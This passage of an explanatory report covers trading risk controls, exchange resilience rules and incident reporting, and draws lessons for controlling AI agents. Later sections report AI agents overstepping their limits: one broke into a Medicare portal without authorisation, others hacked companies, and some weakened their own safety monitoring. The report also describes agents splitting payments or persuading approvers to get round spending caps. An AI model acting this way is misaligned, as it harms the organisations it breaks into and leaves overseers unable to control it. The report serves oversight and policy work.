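The rule requires the broker to have "direct and exclusive control" of the checks. A broker can buy the software from another company, but not from the customer or its affiliates, and only the broker's staff can adjust a customer's limit during the day. Otherwise, the SEC argued, the customer would in effect be "policing itself". A fund that hopes to recover its losses by trading more has a reason to raise its own limit, and the broker, which must pay if the fund can't, has a reason to refuse. The SEC made one exception. A customer that is itself a registered broker can take over checks that depend on knowing the final client, such as watching for insider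 trading, but the broker with market access remains responsible.

Several firms wanted the exchanges to run the checks, since every order passes through an exchange. The SEC let brokers use exchanges' tools as part of their system but kept the brokers responsible for the checks. It also made each broker's chief executive certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

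Knight Capital was a broker whose trading, for itself and for customers, made up about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, about a year after the rule began to apply, one of its systems went out of control for 45 minutes. The account below comes from the SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

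The system was a router that split each customer's order, called a parent order, into smaller child orders for various exchanges. Its code still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter that counted the shares traded and stopped the child orders once the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight's engineers moved the counter elsewhere in the code, and nobody tested whether Power Peg still worked.

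In the summer of 2012 the NYSE was about to start a new programme for small investors' orders, and Knight wrote code to take part. The code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the order setting, or flag, that had once switched Power Peg on. From 27 July a technician installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but missed one. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second technician to check the work.

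On the morning of 1 August, the eighth server therefore still held Power Peg, and orders for the new programme carried the flag that activated it. At 8:01 an internal system began emailing staff about a "Power Peg disabled" error, and it sent 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

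After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth sent out child orders without keeping count, so a customer order for 500 shares could trigger purchases of 500 shares over and over. The faulty code processed 212 customer orders, which produced more than 4 million trades totaling 397 million shares, or almost 1.9 million shares per customer order. The trades averaged about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of a single order would not have stopped them.

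Knight did have controls, and it is instructive to see why they failed:

| Control at Knight | Why it did not stop the orders |
| --- | --- |
| Error checks on customers' orders as they came in | The fault was further along, in the router |
| A cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened |
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up | Knight had not linked it to the systems that sent orders |
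| A screen that showed the firm's positions | It gave no alerts, did not display the limits, and lagged when trading was heavy |

Senior staff saw the position growing when the market opened but couldn't quickly work out where it came from, because the account collected shares from several sources. Engineers then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and Power Peg started up on those as well.

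By the time the orders stopped, Knight had made net purchases of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net sales of about $3.15 billion in 74 others. In 37 stocks, the price had moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the trading. Knight lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions. It agreed to pay a $12 million penalty, let an independent consultant review its software and controls, and adopt the consultant's recommendations. The case was the first enforcement action under the Market Access Rule (SEC, 2013).

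The penalty was under 3% of the loss, so the risk of such a loss had always given Knight a much stronger reason than the rule to get its controls right. The more worrying part of the SEC's order is how Knight had concluded that it complied. Before the rule took effect, its compliance department listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but nobody involved asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply, which the SEC treated as a drafting error that he hadn't noticed.

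The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the episode, and it was probably right about this fault. But Knight had also lost almost $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend drill, and it responded by fixing that desk's system. A working limit on the firm's total exposure helps whatever the cause. If Knight's position grew at an even pace, it passed the $2 million limit on that account in less than a second.

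### The five controls in European law

The EU's version is more detailed. Article 15 of RTS 6, the MiFID II technical standard for firms that trade by algorithm, requires five pre-trade controls for every financial instrument (European Commission, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589*, 2017).

Price collars reject orders priced outside a set range, both order by order and over a set period. A maximum order value caps how much a single order can be worth, and a maximum order volume caps how many shares it can include. Firms need both, because an order for 2 million shares at one cent each is worth only €20,000 but could swamp the order book for that share. Message limits cap how many orders, changes and cancellations a firm can send. Execution throttles switch off a strategy after it has run a set number of times and keep it off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

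A limit on the value of each order is not enough. For example, a firm sets its maximum order value at €5 million, and a bug makes one of its programs send 10,000 orders of €50,000 each in a loop. Every order passes, and the firm has sent €500 million of orders it didn't want. If the firm also caps the total value of the program's orders at €5 million, the loop ends after 100 orders. A message limit may not help. A loop that sends 100 messages a second finishes in under two minutes and never reaches a cap of 500 a second.

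The cumulative limit is harder to set than the limit on single orders. A fund manager may have a good reason to sell €400 million of shares in a day, and a total that allows for this would also let a faulty loop run for a long time. The usual solution is to tie the total to the parent order. If the fund manager asked for €3 million of shares, the child orders should not add up to more than €3 million. ESMA now expects firms to do this, and to check the parent order as well as each child order to catch loops in the program that splits them. The SEC said Knight lacked a similar check, which would have compared the orders leaving its router with the orders that had entered it.

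Article 12 of RTS 6 also requires a kill function, which lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every venue it is connected to in an emergency. A broader kill switch also stops the algorithms from sending new orders. Neither undoes completed trades, so if Knight had used a kill switch after five minutes, it would still have owned the unwanted shares it had bought by then.

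### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London broker meant to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million but, through an input error, created one worth $444 billion. According to notices from the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, Citigroup's controls blocked $255 billion of the basket. The other $189 billion went to an algorithm set to sell it in portions over the day. By the time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges, and prices had dropped sharply for a few minutes, particularly in the Nordic countries.

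Citigroup had no control that would have rejected the whole basket. The trader saw a pop-up with warnings but could dismiss it without scrolling down to read them all. Staff who monitored trading were also slow to pass on alerts. In 2024 the FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million.

Splitting turned one absurd order into a large number of ordinary-looking ones, which is the problem in the €50,000 example. But because the algorithm was selling gradually, it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion when the trader stopped it. Nothing slowed Knight's router in this way. Slowing a program down is a crude control, but it gives people time to notice a mistake.

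After this crash, ESMA and the national supervisors spent 2024 reviewing how investment firms use pre-trade controls. They found that most firms had built these controls into their risk management, but that firms set and ran them in very different ways, which were "not always robust". ESMA's briefing of February 2026 sets out more precise expectations in response.

The briefing separates hard blocks from soft blocks. A hard block stops the order, and the trader cannot override it, even with a colleague's consent, unless the firm first thoroughly reviews the limit. Risk and compliance staff must take part in any change to the limit. ESMA also rules out splitting a blocked order into pieces small enough to pass. A soft block is a warning at a lower threshold, which the trader may override. ESMA recommends that overriding it take some effort, such as typing the order in again. The SEC had suggested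 a similar early warning for credit limits in 2010. Under ESMA's definitions, the part of the Citigroup basket that went through triggered only soft blocks, which were very easy to override.

Hard blocks are mandatory in the EU and soft blocks are strongly recommended, but firms set the limits for both. This is the main weakness of the approach, since a limit of €10 billion would count as a hard block but never stop an order. ESMA tries to address this by asking firms to justify their limits with data and count how often each one is triggered. A limit that never triggers may be too high to matter, and traders will learn to dismiss a warning that appears every hour.

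ESMA also notes that some firms use reinforcement learning, neural networks or generative AI to produce trading signals, which conventional algorithms then turn into orders, often with no human involved. These firms must take into account the full range of signals the system might produce, including when the same inputs can produce different outputs.

A firm can choose a limit for a deterministic program by replaying last year's market data, noting the largest order the program would have sent, and setting the limit a little above that. With a non-deterministic model, one replay gives only one sample of what the model might do, and the next may contain a much larger order. Even if the firm ran hundreds of replays, a rare signal might not appear in any of them. ESMA leaves the method to firms, and it seems safer to base the limit on how much the firm can afford to lose, which doesn't depend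 on the model.

ESMA takes nearly the same position as the SEC on client trading through a broker's membership, which the EU calls direct electronic access. The broker must apply its own controls, separate from the client's, and nobody else may change them.

### From orders to agents' actions

Most of these controls have a counterpart for an AI agent that buys things or changes computer systems on a company's behalf:

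| Control in trading | A counterpart for an AI agent |
| --- | --- |
| Price collar | Refuse a purchase far above the usual price |
| Maximum order value | Cap each payment |
| Maximum order volume | Cap the number of records or computers that one command can change |
| Message limit | Cap emails or requests per minute |
| Execution throttle | Pause after a set number of repeats until a named person restarts the agent |
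| Kill function | Cancel pending actions and withdraw the agent's passwords and permissions |

The idea has developed furthest in payments. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, Bank Underground, suggests that regulators could cap the value or volume of payments from digital wallets that agents control, limit what the wallets may pay for, and have unusual payments flagged and escalated. Regulators could also prepare powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. The post describes these controls as a way to give AI systems tools under conditions that people can later tighten or relax.

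The SEC's example of the five exchanges also applies to AI agents. An agent may be able to spend through a bank account, a company card and three online shops, none of which has a record of the others' totals. The company could try to build a central counter to track total spending, or it could limit the agent to a fifth of its budget in each place, which is less flexible but needs no counter.

At least one AI company already has a kill function for agents. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. If Knight's losses built up evenly, it was losing about $10 million a minute, so a 35-second delay would have cost it roughly $6 million. Knight spent nearly all of its 45 minutes working out what was wrong, so the time it takes to give the halt order matters much more than the 35 seconds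 that follow.

The comparison has limits. OpenAI's figure is for stopping the model's output, and a program that an agent has already started on another computer may keep running after the output stops. A pre-trade control also acts before the order is sent, so 35 seconds is a very long time by comparison, and an agent can delete a database in one command.

### Can a limit measure the harm?

Limits on orders work because money can be added up. Two orders of €50,000 use twice as much of a limit as one, and the firm knows roughly how much it can lose on both. An agent's actions don't usually add up this way. Deleting a thousand temporary files may be harmless and deleting one file of customer records disastrous, yet under a cap on the number of deletions, the disaster counts as the smaller event.

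Some harms do have a usable count, such as the number of customer records an agent reads or the number of people outside the company it emails. Like the signals for a halt, limits on these counts would catch an agent stuck in a loop but not a single bad decision.

Money isn't a perfect measure in markets either. A firm's capital limit reflects how much the firm could lose, but not how its orders affect other traders. People who traded the 37 stocks that Knight moved most got better or worse prices depending on which side they were on. ESMA considers it good practice for firms to measure during the day how far their own orders are moving the market and to adjust their limits accordingly. It is hard to think of an equivalent for an agent that writes contracts or software.

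The parts of the Market Access Rule that don't involve amounts may transfer better. A broker must block an order in a security that the customer may not trade, even if the order is for one share. Similarly, a company can bar its agent from the payroll system or from sending files outside the company, without estimating how much harm any one breach would do. But somebody has to list what is forbidden in advance. A broker's list covers a known set of securities, while an agent that can use the whole internet will come across things that nobody thought to list. A company can instead list what the agent may do, but then the agent will often get stuck.

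### Keeping the limit out of the agent's reach

Power Peg caused a great deal of damage, but it could not have edited Knight's position screen or raised the $2 million cap. An AI agent with access to a company's code and settings might be able to do both. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its agents had weakened the safety monitoring that covered them.

Trading rules include defences against getting around limits, because regulators expected people to try it. The SEC would not let customers control their own limits, and ESMA does not want traders to change a hard block or slice an order to get under it. These provisions are probably more useful for AI agents than those written for faulty code. An agent that cannot pay $12,000 under a $10,000 limit might try two payments of $6,000, without bad intent, because it is persistent in finishing its task. Each task therefore needs a limit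 on its total, as parent orders have.

ESMA suggests that firms should, where possible, write hard limits into the algorithm's own code. This is fine for a trading program, which cannot rewrite itself, but it would be a mistake for agents. A coding agent may be able to change the file that contains the limit, so the limit belongs in a separate system that the agent cannot access. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) from June, which record discussions among firms, academics and officials, mention "execution boundaries" of this type. These separate a language model's unpredictable reasoning from the predictable systems that carry out actions. For example, the agent might write a payment request, and a simple program that holds the bank password would check it against the limits and either pay or refuse. The members thought that the technical means for such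 guardrails were increasingly well established.

An agent that can't change a limit can still ask a person to raise it, and a language model can write a persuasive request. ESMA's refusal to accept a colleague's consent makes sense here, since the person who approves the change should be someone who will review the limit, not just the request. Many companies rely on a person to approve an agent's actions one at a time, which in trading terms is a soft block. A person who has approved 200 harmless actions in a row is likely to approve the next one without reading it, much as the Citigroup trader dismissed his warnings. Members of the consortium also said that human approval may not be practical everywhere and suggested simulated exercises instead.

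### When the kill switch is the problem

A kill switch can itself cause harm. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for the February meeting report that some members worried that shutting off a faulty system could impede payments across the financial system. These were the members' views, not the Bank's policy. The worry is reasonable, because banks and companies rely on money arriving on time to make their own payments. If a large bank stopped its payment agent at noon, firms with no connection to the fault could run short by the afternoon. At the June meeting, one member nevertheless suggested that agents which actively drive the behaviour of large numbers of customers would need stronger controls, including kill switches. Harm from those agents could also spread quickly.

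European trading law deals with a smaller version of this problem. Article 14 of RTS 6, in *Resilience of Trading Systems*, requires a firm to be able to shut down a trading algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions, to have other arrangements for managing the remaining orders and positions, and to test its plans every year. The alternative to a payment agent could be a simple program that keeps paying regular bills from a list people have already approved, while staff handle everything else by hand.

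Such a fallback would need as much testing as the agent it replaces. When Knight's engineers removed the new code from seven servers, they restored a version that had run for years without trouble but contained the fault.

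## Resilience and incident reporting at exchanges

Pre-trade controls protect the market from a broker's faulty software. An exchange's own software can also fail, which affects every broker connected to it. For about 25 years the SEC handled this risk through its voluntary Automation Review Policies. Written after the 1987 crash, they asked exchanges to plan and test their computer capacity, commission independent reviews and report serious outages to the agency.

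### Three failures in seventeen months

On 23 March 2012 BATS Global Markets, which ran one of the largest US stock exchanges, tried to list its own shares there. Investors had agreed to pay $16 a share. A software fault disrupted trading in stocks whose ticker symbols came early in the alphabet, including BATS's own, and within seconds its shares were trading for less than a cent. An erroneous trade on the exchange also triggered a trading halt in Apple shares. BATS cancelled the trades in its own shares and withdrew the listing the same day.

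Two months later Nasdaq held the opening auction for Facebook. Its program calculated an opening price from the waiting orders, checked whether anyone had cancelled an order in the meantime, and if so started again. This worked for small listings, but investors cancelled Facebook orders so often that each calculation was out of date before it finished, and the program kept restarting. Staff got trading started by bypassing the check, without understanding that this would leave some orders out. More than 30,000 orders were then stuck in the system for over two hours, and brokers didn't know whether their customers had bought shares. Nasdaq paid a $10 million penalty in 2013. The SEC had no resilience rule to enforce, so its case rested largely on Nasdaq's failure to follow its own published rules.

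On 22 August 2013, trading in every Nasdaq-listed stock stopped for about three hours because the program that combined quotes and trades in those stocks from all venues failed. Another exchange had been connecting and disconnecting repeatedly, which used up the program's capacity, and a software flaw kept the backup from taking over. Trading stopped even on exchanges whose own systems had no fault.

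The SEC had already proposed a binding rule in March 2013, before the August outage, though the outage probably made the rule harder to oppose. The SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) in November 2014, and most of its duties began a year later.

### Which firms and which systems

The current text of *Regulation SCI* (2014), in eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, covers the stock and options exchanges, FINRA, the clearing agencies that settle trades, the operators of the combined data feeds, and the larger alternative trading systems, which are private trading venues. An alternative trading system is covered if, in at least four of the previous six months, it handled at least 1% of the dollar volume in all exchange-listed US stocks, or at least 5% in a single stock and 0.25% in all of them. The rule covers a few dozen organisations. It doesn't cover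 ordinary brokers, however large, so it would not have covered Knight Capital.

For these organisations, the rule applies to any system that directly supports trading, settlement, order routing, market data, regulation or surveillance. Its security duties also cover "indirect" systems, such as an office network through which an intruder could reach the matching engine. The SEC dropped a plan to include systems used only for development and testing.

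Stricter duties apply to "critical" systems, which include those that run settlement, openings and closings on a stock's listing exchange, trading halts, initial public offerings and the combined data feeds. Any other system that the market badly needs and can hardly replace is also critical. The system that ran the Facebook auction and the data feed involved in August 2013 would both have qualified.

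On 8 July 2015, a few months before the rule took effect, a faulty software update stopped trading on the NYSE for more than three and a half hours. Investors kept trading NYSE-listed stocks elsewhere. Because other venues could replace the exchange, its outage did less damage than the much smaller failure of one data program two years before.

Organisations must have written procedures "reasonably designed" to keep their systems adequate. These must cover capacity estimates, stress tests, monitoring for faults and the testing of every system change before it goes live. Backup systems must be geographically diverse. After a wide-scale disruption, plans must aim to restore critical systems within two hours and resume trading by the next business day. The drafters were thinking more of events like Hurricane Sandy, which closed the US stock market for two days in October 2012, than of software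 bugs. An exchange that takes three hours to restore a critical system has not automatically broken the rule, because its duty is to have a reasonable plan. Procedures that match recognised industry standards count as reasonable.

### One outage from start to finish

The rule defines three kinds of reportable event. A systems disruption stops or seriously degrades a system's normal operation. A systems intrusion is any unauthorised entry into a system. A systems compliance issue occurs when a system works in a way that breaks securities law or the exchange's own rules, even if it never slows down or crashes. For example, an exchange would have a compliance issue if its software gave some customers' orders a priority that its rulebook did not allow.

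Suppose an exchange lists 600 companies. At 4:00 p.m. on Tuesday 3 March 2026, its closing auctions fail for 40 of them. These auctions set the day's official prices, which funds use to value their holdings. A technician alerts the senior manager responsible for the auction system, and at 4:20 the manager has a reasonable basis to conclude that the system has failed.

The exchange's deadlines run from the moment she reaches that conclusion. It must notify the SEC immediately, and by 4:20 p.m. on Wednesday it must send a written notice that describes the fault and, as far as anyone knows, how many traders it affected and when it will end. The exchange prepares this notice on a best-efforts basis, so it can correct it later. It must also start limiting the harm to investors.

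The exchange must also promptly tell its members. For most events, it need tell only the members it thinks the event affected. But closing auctions on a listing exchange are a critical system, and any impact on a critical system makes the event "major", so the exchange must tell all members. If an intruder had caused the event, the exchange could have delayed telling members while the news would help the attacker, as long as it recorded its reasons. It would still have had to tell the SEC.

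The exchange repairs the auction program on Wednesday night, keeps the SEC updated and closes its investigation on Friday 20 March. Its final report is due five business days later, on 27 March, and must include an estimate of how many parties lost money and how much they lost in total. If the investigation were still open after 30 days, the exchange would have to file an interim report by 2 April and a final one within five business days of closing the investigation. The exchange files these reports on the SEC's *Form SCI*, and the SEC estimates on the form that a response takes 25 hours on average.

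For events with little or no impact, an exchange only has to keep a record of each one and send the SEC a quarterly summary of minor disruptions and intrusions. This reduces paperwork for both sides, but it also gives exchanges a reason to classify events as minor.

The other duties recur on a fixed schedule. Every quarter the organisation reports its material system changes, past and planned. Every year qualified and objective reviewers assess its systems and controls. Their report goes to senior management within 30 days, then to the SEC and the board within another 60. The organisation must also run penetration tests, in which specialists try to break in, at least every three years.

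Each organisation must also identify the members it needs to run an orderly market from its backup site and require them to take part in a test at least once a year, because the site is useless if no market makers can connect to it. The organisation must coordinate these tests across the industry.

### Enforcement and later outages

The first penalty under Regulation SCI came in March 2018, when the NYSE and two sister exchanges paid $14 million to settle several charges. The SEC found that two of the three had not maintained the backup and recovery capability that the rule requires. Most of the case concerned other failures. On 24 August 2015, for example, one of the exchanges applied price limits that its rules did not permit at the time.

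The next case was about reporting an intrusion. In April 2021 an outside party warned Intercontinental Exchange, the NYSE's parent company, about a previously unknown flaw in equipment that staff used to connect remotely. The company found that an intruder had placed malicious code on one device, and spent several days assessing the intrusion before classifying it as minor. The rule allowed companies to wait until the quarterly summary to report minor intrusions. According to the law firm Vedder Price's *SEC Settles Charges Against Exchange for Alleged Failure to Inform SEC*, SEC staff were looking into similar flaws elsewhere when they contacted the exchange on 22 April, before it had contacted them.

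In 2024 Intercontinental Exchange paid a $10 million penalty for failing to report an intrusion to the SEC on time. The SEC did not have to show that the intrusion was serious. An exchange is exempt from the 24-hour deadline only if it can reasonably estimate at once that an event is minor, and Intercontinental Exchange took four days to decide. Two commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the penalty was out of proportion to such a small event. They had a point about the amount, but the SEC's reading of the deadline seems right, because the deadline would have little effect if exchanges could take days to decide whether it applied.

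Exchanges have continued to have outages. On 24 January 2023 the NYSE skipped the opening auctions in many stocks and had to cancel thousands of trades because of a manual error involving its disaster recovery system, a backup that the rule requires. On 3 June 2024 the combined data feed sent out wrong price bands after a software update, which halted trading in dozens of stocks, and Berkshire Hathaway briefly appeared to have lost almost all its value. The operators recovered by switching to a second data centre that was still running the old software.

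It is hard to say whether outages would have been worse without the rule, because the SEC keeps event notices confidential and the visible failures are too few to reveal a trend. In its *Reg. SCI and Form SCI Supporting Statement 2024* (2024), the SEC did not expect the rule to eliminate disruptions and intrusions. It is mildly encouraging that no outage since 2015 has stopped trading in a large part of the US stock market for hours, as the 2013 failure did. Futures markets, which the CFTC regulates and Regulation SCI does not cover, had a worse failure on 28 November 2025, when a cooling fault at a data centre near Chicago halted CME Group's trading for about ten hours.

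The 2024 recovery also shows that distance between data centres isn't enough protection. Two data centres 800 miles apart will survive a hurricane, but both will fail if they install the same bad update. Breeden cites the faulty 2024 update from the security company CrowdStrike, and wants authorities to put more weight on disruption at many firms at once. She asks whether key firms should have completely separate fail-over systems, or be able to rebuild their core systems quickly from bare machines.

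### The attempt to add large brokers

In March 2023 the SEC proposed extending the rule to large brokers, data repositories for certain derivatives, and more clearing agencies. The rule would have covered a broker that held at least 5% of all brokers' assets, or accounted for at least 10% of trading in any of several markets, including US stocks. The SEC expected about 17 brokers to qualify. Knight, which handled about a tenth of US share trading in 2012, would have been near the trading threshold. The proposal would also have required tighter control of outside suppliers, such as cloud companies, and annual penetration tests.

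One argument for including brokers is that an outage at one of the largest could keep millions of investors from trading. Another is that a few firms now handle much of the trading that used to take place on exchanges. But customers can often switch to another broker, whereas nobody else can run a listing exchange's closing auction. Brokers are also already subject to rules on risk controls and business continuity. The case for inclusion is strongest for the few wholesale firms that fill most small investors' orders, and weaker for a bank that qualifies because of the size of its balance sheet.

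The SEC never adopted the proposal. In June 2025, under new leadership, it dropped 14 sets of proposed rules in a notice titled *Withdrawal of Proposed Regulatory Actions*. They included the Regulation SCI expansion and a separate cybersecurity rule for brokers (LexBlog, 2025). Reviving either would require a new proposal, which looks unlikely for now because most proposals on the spring 2026 agenda are deregulatory, according to the law firm Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking* (2026). As of July 2026, the list of covered organisations was the same as before the 2023 proposal.

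### The European rules reach further

MiFID II requires trading venues to have resilient systems, enough capacity for peak volumes and plans for continuing after a failure. The detailed standard for venues, RTS 7, relies more on numerical requirements than Regulation SCI does. It required capacity of at least twice the highest number of messages per second in the previous five years, and for trading to resume within about two hours of a disruptive incident. Regulation SCI's two-hour target applies only to critical systems.

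A quick recovery matters more to European traders. When Euronext, which runs the Paris and Amsterdam exchanges, stopped trading for about three hours in October 2020, little trading moved to rival venues, because traders rely on the main exchange's prices. In 2023 ESMA asked venues to publish plans for outages, including how they would set a closing price.

The broader law is the Digital Operational Resilience Act, or DORA, which has applied since January 2025. It covers many kinds of financial firms, including exchanges, banks, insurers and investment firms, so the large brokers that the SEC failed to bring in are covered in Europe. A firm must notify its supervisor of a major technology incident within four hours of classing it as major, and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The firm must then send an intermediate report within 72 hours of the first notice, and a final report within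 a month of the intermediate one. The law sets criteria for "major", such as the number of clients affected and the length of the outage, so firms have less discretion than under the SEC's exemption for minor events.

DORA also gives EU authorities direct oversight of suppliers they designate as critical. The first list, in November 2025, included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. If a European bank's AI agent causes a major outage, the bank already has to report it, no matter who built the model. But DORA would not help a hospital or a government department that an agent harmed.

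### An agent in a Medicare portal

Australia had such a case in 2026. The dates come from emails and text messages tabled in parliament, which Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) put in chronological order.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. It tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute, then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the server without a password, retrieved public and non-public files, and created a small test file. OpenAI later wrote that it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

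OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing billions of evaluation and training runs. On 10 September, 29 days after that, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address for security tips from the public. Staff there saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email arrived.

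Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on 24 September. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quotes him as saying that OpenAI took "way too long" to tell the government. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* agreed that both the timing and the method of OpenAI's notification were inadequate. It recommends that the government consider mandatory, time-bound reporting of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour. It also criticises the government's own procedures, which were designed for malicious hackers and did not bring the wider questions to ministers early enough.

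In November the Australian government went further and promised to make AI breach reporting compulsory (The Express Tribune, *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*, 2026). The plan includes significant penalties (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026), and the legislation is due in 2027.

### Deadlines for AI developers

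Other governments already have reporting laws for AI developers, or will soon:

| Rule | Who reports | First report due | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation SCI | US exchanges and other core market bodies | Immediately, and in writing within 24 hours | In force |
| DORA | EU financial firms | 4 hours after classing an incident as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | In force |
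| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Due from August 2026, but the EU moved to postpone the high-risk rules on which it depends |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | In force since August 2025 |
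| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days; 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | Due to start in January 2027 |

If these deadlines had applied to the Medicare breach and run from 12 August, a report would have been due by 13 August under the 24-hour rule for exchanges, by 15 August under New York's rule and by 27 August under California's. All three dates are before 10 September, so even the slowest rule would have helped.

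But the breach would probably not have counted as an incident under the American state laws. The "critical safety incidents" in SB 53 include a loss of control over a model that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law sets at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. They also include a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent that breaks into a statistics portal and reads some files does none of these things. New York's law, as amended, uses similar definitions. Regulation SCI sets no such threshold for intrusions, and even a harmless one goes into a quarterly summary.

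Article 73 would not have applied either, because it covers high-risk products on the EU market and this was an internal agent. The closest rule is in the voluntary code under Article 55, which OpenAI has signed and which allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model. But the report would go to the European Commission's AI Office, which has no duty to run Australia's portal or warn its operators.

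Exempting test systems, as Regulation SCI does, would also be a mistake for AI agents. A test copy of a matching engine trades with nobody, so its failures are harmless. An AI agent in a training or evaluation run may have access to the real internet, as the agent in June did, and a company is likely to give an unfinished model fewer safeguards than one it sells.

### What makes an exchange's reports possible

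Regulation SCI works tolerably well partly because the SEC deals with only a few dozen organisations, each of which knows which SEC staff to call. Similarly, only a handful of companies train the most powerful AI models. New York has put its new AI office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which already supervises banks and insurers. A reporting duty that extended to every company running agents on someone else's model would cover many more organisations.

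An exchange also has a list of its systems and of the members who depend on them. OpenAI could at least search its records, but the system its agent broke into belonged to a government agency that was not its customer. OpenAI had no established contact there, which helps explain why it emailed a public inbox. A regulator could easily fix this by naming one office to receive reports at any hour and pass them on to whoever was affected. The SEC's form and its requirement to notify at once serve much the same purpose.

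Normal service is harder to recognise for an AI agent than for an exchange. If an auction produces no price at 4:00 p.m., the failure is obvious. The agent that entered the Medicare portal did not crash or slow down, so its uptime was normal. The nearest category in Regulation SCI is the compliance issue, where a system works but breaks the rules. To use it, a developer would have to write down what its agents may not do, such as getting past a login or running commands on another organisation's server, and treat each breach as reportable whether or not it caused harm. Minor breaches could go in a quarterly summary. Reporting every breach would also give the regulator a count of near misses, which thresholds based on deaths or damage cannot provide.

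Exchanges have another reason to be honest about outages, because their members notice them within seconds. Outsiders can't see intrusions, and even the NYSE's parent company reported one late. AI incidents are also often hidden from outsiders. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI did not confirm that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki until Reuters reported it, although some employees had known for weeks.

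The victim of a break-in by an AI agent sometimes learns of it before the agent's developer does. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports, citing people familiar with the investigation, that an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that OpenAI did not notice until well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted. The Australian review argues that developers have the best view of how their models behave. They do hold the best records, but they evidently don't always notice problems in time. A reporting scheme should therefore let the organisations that agents break into report as well, and require the developer to search its logs when one does.

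A reporting deadline can't start until somebody at the company knows about the incident. Of the 83 days between the Medicare breach and OpenAI's email, 54 passed before the security team recorded the breach internally, and a 24-hour rule would not have shortened that period. Regulation SCI addresses this delay with a separate duty to monitor systems for possible events, which none of the AI reporting deadlines replaces.

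## Audit trails and algorithm identifiers

A supervisor learns from an incident report that a system failed, but needs an audit trail to work out who did what. An audit trail is a time-stamped record of orders, changes, cancellations and trades that links each one to whoever sent it. In May 2010 the US had several partial audit trails but no complete one, so SEC and CFTC staff spent months piecing together that month's crash from separate records.

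### The records of 2010

The oldest source was the "blue sheet", a questionnaire on blue paper that the SEC and the exchanges sent to brokers to find out who had traded a stock. An electronic version replaced the paper in the late 1980s and is still in use. Blue sheets cover only completed trades. If a trader places 5,000 orders and cancels 4,990, the broker's reply lists only the ten that were filled.

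Some audit trails did include orders, but each covered only part of the market. FINRA's predecessor had to build one for Nasdaq stocks after a 1996 settlement with the SEC, and a group of options exchanges had to build another after a settlement in 2000. Combining them was slow and error-prone, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Two sets of records often had no field in common, so staff could not always match an order in one to the resulting trade in the other. Each broker issued its own account numbers, so a fund that traded through three brokers looked like three customers.

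The SEC proposed a single audit trail on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, according to the timeline in its *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)*. *Government in the Dark*, by the brokers' trade association SIFMA, describes the system as a response to the crash. The SEC had almost certainly started drafting earlier, but the crash made the need hard to dispute.

### A number for each large trader

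The SEC began with a simpler measure, Rule 13h-1, which it adopted in 2011. Under the rule, a trader must register with the SEC if it trades at least 2 million shares or $20 million of US-listed securities in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a month. The SEC assigns the trader a number, which the trader gives to every broker it uses. Brokers keep the number with their records of the trader's transactions and send both to the SEC on request.

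A fund that buys 700,000 shares through each of three brokers in one day has bought 2.1 million and must register with the SEC as a large trader, although each broker saw only a third of the total. SEC staff can use the fund's large trader identification number to add the three purchases together. But the records still come through the blue-sheet system, so they leave out orders that were never executed.

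### Following one order

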